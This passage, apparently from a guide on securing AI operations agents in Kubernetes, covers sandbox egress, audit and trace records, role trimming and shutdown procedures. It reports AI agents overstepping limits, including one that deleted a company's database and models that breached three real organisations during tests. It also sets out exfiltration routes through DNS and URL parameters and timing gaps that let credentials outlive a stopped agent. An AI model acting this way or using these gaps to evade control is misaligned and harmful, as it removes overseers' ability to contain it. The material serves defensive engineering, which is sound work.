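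Ordinary network policies also identify outside destinations by IP address, and the addresses behind a service such as a model endpoint change. An allowlist by host name needs a plugin that supports it, such as Cilium, which tracks the addresses for each permitted name. Agent Sandbox demonstrates this on a Google cluster with two sandboxes that have different identities. A policy allows only the first to reach GitHub, so copying a repository works in the first sandbox and fails in the second until another policy allows the second identity. The demonstration checks what the running cluster allows, but it tests only one destination and doesn't include a deliberate attempt to bypass the policy.

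Tool servers need egress limits too. An agent whose own pod has no outside connection can still leak private data by posting it to a public issue tracker through a tool server.

### What an allowlist leaves open

Looking up a host name sends that name outside the sandbox, so a script can leak data by putting it in the name. The cloud vendor Novita AI points out that some systems block requests to unapproved hosts but still let the lookups out. Podala Narasimha's example policy has this weakness because it permits lookups of any name. A stricter policy would permit only the names the agent needs. In METR's most restricted setup, the node answers the sandbox's lookups with placeholder addresses, and a proxy outside the sandbox makes the real connection only if the host is approved.

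Data can also leave through a permitted destination. To work, an agent must send its context to the model endpoint, including any private data in it. Blocking the sandbox's access to the endpoint only partly helps, because whatever a script prints normally returns to the context, where it is sent to the model. Podala Narasimha therefore relies on keeping passwords and personal data out of tool output, and on contracts with the model's provider.

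For other destinations, a proxy can restrict the kind of request. METR's proxy normally permits only requests that fetch something, with an exception that lets agents copy code from GitHub but not upload code to it. METR warns that even a request to fetch a page can carry information in its address. Such a proxy makes it harder to send out large files, but an agent could still send a password in the address.

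### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

No egress policy can block every route, so it helps to ask whether a given session has anything worth stealing and whether an attacker can influence it. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out. As Podala Narasimha describes it, the rule concerns three properties of a session:

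- The agent takes in untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive data or privileged actions.
- It can communicate externally or change state.

Unless a person approves its actions, an agent session should have at most two of these three properties: untrusted input, sensitive access, and external communication. In the cluster, rules about which tools the agent may call can keep out untrusted input, RBAC and careful placement of secrets remove sensitive access, and egress policy removes external communication.

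Meta's version is stricter for an operations agent because it counts changes of state as well as messages. An agent that reads logs and restarts services has all three properties even if egress policy blocks every outside connection:

| Session | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Sends data out or changes state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that reads logs and reports internally | Yes | Yes | No |
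| Agent that restarts what an engineer names, without reading logs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that reads logs and restarts services | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the rule, the last agent needs approval for its restarts. A team could instead run the first two as separate agents, but only if a person decides what passes between them. If the first agent's report goes straight to the second, text from a log reaches the agent that makes changes, and that agent then has untrusted input.

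The Rule of Two is a good way to find sessions that an attacker could exploit, but it is much less useful against overreach, which needs no attacker. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database apparently acted on ordinary files from its own project, so it would have counted as having only sensitive access and the ability to change things. The rule would have allowed it to run without approval.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Google clusters

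How much of this a team has to build depends on its cloud provider. Podala Narasimha compares the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon (EKS), Microsoft (AKS) and Google (GKE), based on their documentation in late 2026:

| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated runtime | None managed; the team installs gVisor or Kata | Kata, on Azure Linux nodes | gVisor |
| Agent Sandbox | Open-source version | Open-source version | Managed add-on |
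| Allowlist by host name | Needs Cilium or a proxy | Paid add-on that uses Cilium | Built in, with Google's newer network layer |

Google's managed Agent Sandbox, generally available since May 2026 (Royal and Hockin, 2026, *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*), requires the least work. Podala Narasimha says the managed version blocks sandbox traffic by default. The open-source version leaves the public internet open, so a team that moves between the two should test which behaviour it has.

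The host-name filters also have limits. Google's handles at most 50 addresses per name. Microsoft warns of slower performance above about 1,000 requests per second from one pod, a rate few operations agents will approach.

On Amazon's service, the team is responsible for installing and updating the runtime. METR's platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud, shows that this is feasible. It offers gVisor and two types of virtual machine, including Kata, but its documentation includes pages of rules about which network settings are compatible.

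### When written isolation isn't effective

METR's documentation also shows how isolation can be lost without an error. The standard template for its sandboxes uses gVisor, but if a test author defines a container without naming a runtime, that container runs on the node's own kernel unless the operator has set a different default. Kubernetes has no default runtime class to apply in this case. METR warns users not to assume gVisor is in use without checking the final configuration.

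The platform handles another mistake better, when a test asks to keep one container on an internal network and give another internet access. The platform can grant internet access only to a whole sandbox, so it refuses to run the test. The author then has to correct the configuration, and no container gets internet access by accident.

A rule can also fail because the component that receives it can't evaluate it. Kagenti, the agent platform that Red Hat's engineer tried, controls traffic between pods with Istio. In the mode Kagenti uses, each node runs a proxy called ztunnel, which checks the identity opening each connection but doesn't read the HTTP requests inside it. The engineer reports that ztunnel ignores a rule limiting agents to the GET and POST methods, and that enforcing it requires another proxy.

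The engineer tested the namespace rules but describes no test of the method rule. That rule's effect depends on how ztunnel handles a condition it can't check. If ztunnel ignores only that condition, agents can send DELETE requests that the written policy forbids. If it refuses all requests covered by the rule, it also blocks legitimate ones, which is inconvenient but safe. Sending one DELETE request to a harmless test service would show which it does.

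Such mistakes can affect other organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic attributed the problem to configuration. Because these were security tests, they don't indicate how often an operations agent would do the same, but they show that experienced testers can be wrong about what their own environment allows.

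A team can check its own isolation by running a short script in a sandbox created exactly as the agent's are. The script looks for a ServiceAccount token and compares the sandbox's kernel with the node's. It also tries to connect to the API server, a tool server, the cloud provider's credential address and an outside host that isn't on the allowlist. All of these connections should fail. The script should then try a permitted host to confirm that the network works. Trying only the permitted host isn't enough, because that connection would succeed even on a cluster that doesn't restrict network access.

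## Recording what agents did and stopping them

Some harmful actions, such as restarting the wrong service, pass every check. The team then has to find out which agent acted and why, and may need to stop it before it acts again.

### Three records of one restart

Suppose the operations agent restarts "checkout" through the gateway and a tool server that several agents share. The agent's own log has the best evidence of why, since it can include the alert, the log lines the agent read and the reason in the model's output. But the agent's code writes this log, so an attacker who takes over the agent can alter it or leave things out. The gateway's log is more reliable because the agent can't write to it. For each call, it contains the tool name, the arguments, the decision to allow or deny it and any approval, but it doesn't include calls that bypassed the gateway.

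The API server's audit log can also cover calls that reached the API server without going through the gateway. Each entry gives the requester, the time, the verb and the object. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the API server records nothing unless someone gives it a file of audit rules. Even with that file, it doesn't record a request that matches no rule, because the default level is "None", as Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* explains.

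The rules also set how much detail each entry contains. At the "Metadata" level, restarting "checkout" and scaling it to zero can produce the same kind of entry, a patch to the same Deployment by the same account. The "Request" level adds the contents of the patch, which distinguish the two. A rule that names Deployments doesn't cover their scale endpoint, so the team has to list both. Using the "Request" level for everything would be a mistake, because the log would then contain every secret that anyone creates. The example policy in the documentation keeps secrets at "Metadata".

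The log entry for the restart records the tool server's account, so it doesn't show which agent requested it. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* shows that the identity behind a pod's token also includes the pod's name and a token ID. These distinguish two copies of the tool server, but not the agents that call them.

The audit log also leaves out actions outside the cluster. If the agent deletes a virtual machine through the cloud provider, the request appears in the provider's own log, which the team has to collect separately.

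Kernel events can reveal actions that are missing from an agent's log. eBPF runs small programs inside the kernel, which first checks that they will finish and won't corrupt its memory. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to monitor an agent's system calls and read its encrypted traffic. With system calls alone, the restart appears as a connection from the agent to the gateway and another from the tool server to the API server, and a shutdown would look the same. Kernel events are more useful for scripts, since they can show that a script opened a token file even if the agent's log mentions only "analyse error rates".

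Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports that for every action an agent writes in its log, the kernel record contains about seven processes. Sysdig, which sells such monitoring, made this early observation, and the announcement includes no explanation of how it got the figure. The product covers coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, whose shell commands can each start several processes, while an operations agent that only calls tool servers might not start any.

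### Joining the records

A trace identifier is a label that each component copies into its own record of a task. For example, the agent's code might create the label "c41e" (shortened here) when the alert about "checkout" arrives. A Model Context Protocol convention reserves the key `traceparent` in each tool call's `_meta` field for this label. The gateway logs the call with the label and forwards both.

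Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the protocol's Ruby library passes the label through unchanged but leaves the tool server's developer to connect it to a tracing system.

The label gets lost at the API server. According to Kubernetes, the API server can produce its own traces but doesn't use the trace information on incoming requests, because it is often a public endpoint. Podala Narasimha's account of this restart ends with a single trace from the alert to the audit entry, but the standard mechanisms don't produce such a trace by themselves.

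One solution is for the tool server to put the label in the change itself. A restart already writes the current time into the pod template, and the tool server can add "c41e" next to it. If the audit rules record the contents of patches, the label then appears in the audit log. With invented times, the joined record might look like this:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Agent's log | Alert about "checkout" starts task c41e |
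| 12:00:20 | Gateway's log | Restart of "checkout" held for approval, c41e |
| 12:04:10 | Gateway's log | Engineer approves; call forwarded, c41e |
| 12:04:10 | Kernel events | Tool server's process connects to the API server |
| 12:04:11 | Audit log | Tool server's account patches "checkout"; the patch contains c41e |
| 12:04:12 | Audit log | Control plane creates new pods |

Unlike the audit log, the gateway identifies the agent in its entries. The kernel entry has no label, so the team has to match it by process, pod and time. Coralogix, a monitoring vendor, documents an eBPF tool that can read trace labels in network requests and add them to outgoing ones, which would make the match more certain.

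Reads are harder to trace because they make no change to which the tool server could add the label. If two agents fetch the same Deployment through one tool server in the same second, the audit log alone can't show which agent made which request.

Even a partial trace can save time. In a post for CNCF, Willem Berroubache describes a security platform, still in development at the telecoms company Orange, whose agents attach one trace identifier to every task and log entry. In one case, his team used it to explain an automated decision to a colleague in about fifteen minutes, which he estimates would otherwise have taken a day.

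### Trimming a role to what the agent used

Because audit logs show which permissions an account has used, a team can propose a smaller role:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{granted}} \cap R_{\text{used}}.$$

If a role grants 60 combinations of verb, resource and namespace, and a month of logs shows nine in use, the proposal keeps those nine and drops the other 51. The older tool audit2rbac builds roles from audit logs in a similar way.

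*KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for the same purpose. It collects audit logs, network flows and records of what happened inside containers, then condenses them by service, which cuts the text by up to 99.96%. To trim a role, a model summarises the permissions used in the logs, checks the service's configuration for risks, looks for excessive rules in the role, compares the role with the logs, recommends cuts and then writes the new role. A person decides whether to apply it.

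The researchers tested the system on two demonstration shops, Google's Online Boutique and Microsoft's AKS Store Demo, which ran in a real cluster with simulated customers. Both are made of ordinary services, not AI agents. To test trimming, the researchers used configurations with excess permissions, some of which they had added themselves. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision $p$ (the share of the system's choices that were right) and recall $r$ (the share of the right choices that it made):

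$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}.$$

The average F1 scores were:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Create a role | 1.00 | 0.607 |
| Trim a role | 0.953 | 0.808 |
| Create a network policy | 0.935 | 0.793 |
| Trim a network policy | 0.961 | 0.504 |
| Trim a Deployment | 0.929 | 0.728 |

When GPT-4o trimmed roles, its precision was perfect and its recall was 0.914, mainly because it left some unused permissions in place, which is safer for keeping a service running than removing permissions it needs. When creating roles, audit2rbac found every permission in use, but its precision was only 0.208, so about four in five of the rules it wrote were unnecessary. Sgan Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to how requests are grouped, since audit2rbac groups them by user and their system groups them by pod. Neither method would distinguish between agents that share a tool server, so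 a team would also need the gateway's log.

GPT-4o's score for creating roles fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.735 when the researchers added explanations of the log data to the prompts. More importantly, they derived the correct answers from the logs, so the scores measure how well a role matches past use, not whether the services would keep working with the new roles.

### Rare needs and past misuse

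The first problem with trimming is that it removes permissions that an agent needs but rarely uses. In the demonstration shops, the condensed audit logs hardly changed after about 1.75 days, because the simulated customers kept doing the same things. An operations agent's work depends on what breaks. If it needs a permission on average once every $m$ days, at random times, the chance that the permission doesn't appear in $w$ days of logs is

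$$e^{-w/m}.$$

A permission needed about once every 90 days has a 72% chance of not appearing in a 30-day log, and a 98% chance for a 1.75-day log. If the agent's role were cut down to the permissions in the log, the agent would get a 403 during an unusual outage, when the missing permission matters most. A full year of logs reduces the chance of missing it to about 2%, but the agent keeps its broad role during that year.

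Sgan Cohen and colleagues recommend generating representative traffic before trimming permissions. For an operations agent, that means rehearsing rare incidents, such as a bad release that needs a rollback, in a test cluster and adding the permissions used there to the log. Alternatively, the team can give a rarely needed permission to the on-call engineer and let the agent ask for help.

The second problem is that trimming treats past misuse as normal work. Suppose a misleading log line led the agent to restart "cart" three weeks ago and nobody noticed. The log then contains a patch in "prod-cart", so the proposed role keeps that permission. Trimming compares the role with what the agent did, not with what its tasks required, so an agent that has already used all of its excess permissions would lose none of them.

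To avoid this, someone has to compare each permission used with the task that used it. A trace identifier helps by linking each patch to an alert or a request. A reviewer who finds that the only patch in "prod-cart" came from an alert about "checkout" can question that patch before approving the role.

Trimming also can't make a role more precise than RBAC allows, so a trimmed role that permits a restart still permits a shutdown.

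### Alerts and blocks

A record is useful during an incident only if something checks it quickly. Falco, an open-source monitor, compares kernel events with rules and raises an alert when, for example, a program starts an unexpected shell or opens an unusual network connection. The shell is already running when the alert is raised, but Tetragon, also open source, can stop the process as well. Podala Narasimha gives a Tetragon policy that kills any sandboxed process that tries to open a file in the directories that normally hold Kubernetes or Amazon tokens. Opening a credential stored anywhere else wouldn't trigger this policy.

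Blocking in the kernel works well for sandboxes, where the team can list things that should never happen. It works much less well for the restart of "checkout", because the tool server's connection to the API server looks the same from the kernel whether the request is good or bad. The gateway and admission policies are better places to block the restart.

Audit logs only detect actions, and alerts based on them can arrive late. When the API server sends log entries to an outside system, it batches them by default and may wait up to 30 seconds before sending a batch, while the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. The default buffer for these batches holds 10,000 entries, and the server drops some if it overflows. Kubernetes offers a stricter mode in which a request fails if the server can't log its arrival, but then a fault in the logging system can stop work across the cluster.

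Alerts can cover more kinds of behaviour than blocks because a false alarm takes someone's attention but doesn't stop a repair, as a false block does. Podala Narasimha suggests raising an alert when an agent uses a new verb, works in a new namespace or makes an unusual number of calls, and when the gateway refuses many calls in a short time. If an agent makes 2,000 calls a day and a rule wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has 20 false alerts a day to check, and the rule would interrupt 20 legitimate calls if it were set to block. Help Net Security reports that Sysdig's policies start in alert mode and can block later, so a team can count the false alarms first.

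Comparing an agent's actions with its past behaviour has the same weakness as trimming. If the agent restarted "cart" during the period that defines normal behaviour, the next restart of "cart" won't stand out. A fixed rule, such as an alert whenever an agent handling one service changes another, doesn't depend on the agent's history.

### Stopping an agent

When an alert turns out to be real, someone has to stop the agent. Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, scales it to zero, cuts its network access and ends its gateway sessions. These steps take effect at different speeds:

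| Step | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Delete role bindings | On the next request after the API server registers the change |
| Delete the pod | Its token fails at the API server no later than 60 seconds after the pod's deletion timestamp |
| End gateway sessions | On the next call, if the gateway checks the session every time |
| Cut network access | Depends on the network plugin, especially for connections already open |
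| Revoke AWS sessions | AWS allows about 30 seconds for the change to spread |
| Change a Google Cloud policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or more |

Deleting an agent's role bindings may not stop it, because its own account may not have any. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, the tool servers hold the permissions. Deleting a tool server's bindings stops every agent that uses it, including any halfway through a legitimate repair. Ending the agent's gateway sessions is more precise. The gateway should also cancel any calls still waiting for approval, or an engineer could approve one after the team has stopped the agent.

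If a Deployment manages the pod, deleting the pod doesn't help for long, because Kubernetes creates a replacement with a new token. The team has to scale the Deployment to zero. Even then, a service that checks tokens itself, without asking the API server, accepts a deleted pod's token until it expires, by default an hour after it was issued. If the gateway works this way, a stolen token could still open new sessions. A token created by hand and stored in a secret may never expire, and stops working only when the team deletes that secret or the account.

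Kubernetes cannot revoke a single short-lived token because it keeps no central list of the tokens it issues. An administrator can invalidate all of a ServiceAccount's tokens by deleting and recreating the account, but the new account has the old permissions unless the administrator also deletes the bindings.

Cutting network access can fail in a similar way. Ordinary Kubernetes network policies are additive, so a new "quarantine" policy that allows nothing doesn't cancel an older one that allows gateway traffic. The team has to remove the older policy, change the pod's labels so that policy no longer applies, or use a network plugin that supports explicit denials.

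### The cloud credential that outlives its binding

Cloud credentials can outlast all these steps. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, an association links a pod's ServiceAccount to a cloud role. AWS's *delete-pod-identity-association* warns that credentials already issued may remain valid after someone deletes the association. Temporary role credentials last an hour by default, and administrators can extend this to 12 hours.

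Suppose the agent gets a 60-minute credential at 12:00 and the team deletes the association at 12:05. If the credential was issued at time $t_0$, lasts for $L$ and loses its association at time $t_1$, it remains valid for another

$$t_0 + L - t_1 = \text{12:00} + 60\ \text{min} - \text{12:05} = 55\ \text{min}.$$

If the credential lasted 12 hours, it would remain valid for another 11 hours and 55 minutes. Deleting the pod doesn't shorten either period if a script has already copied the credential elsewhere.

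The danger of a stolen credential depends on what the cloud role permits. In Podala Narasimha's design, the role permits only calls to the model, so a thief could run up a bill for 55 minutes. If a role permits deleting virtual machines, 55 minutes is long enough to remove every node in the cluster.

The team therefore has to revoke the credential separately. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that AWS does this by attaching a rule to the role that denies everything to sessions that started before a cut-off time. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future to give the rule time to spread. Sessions that start after the cut-off work normally, so the team should delete the association first to prevent the agent from getting a new credential. The rule also ends the sessions of everyone else who uses the role, which is a good reason to give each agent its own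 role.

Delays are longer on Google Cloud, where a change to an access policy typically takes 2 minutes to spread but can take 7 minutes or more, according to Google's *Access change propagation*. An agent that makes one request per second could make about 120 more requests before a typical change takes effect, and 420 if the change takes 7 minutes.

Stopping the agent doesn't undo its changes. If the agent set "checkout" to zero replicas just before the team stopped it, the control plane still removes the pods under its own identity. A scheduled job that the agent created keeps running under the job's ServiceAccount, and another agent may act on a ticket that the stopped agent wrote. The team has to find each change in the joined record and decide whether to reverse it, starting with the replica count because "checkout" is down.
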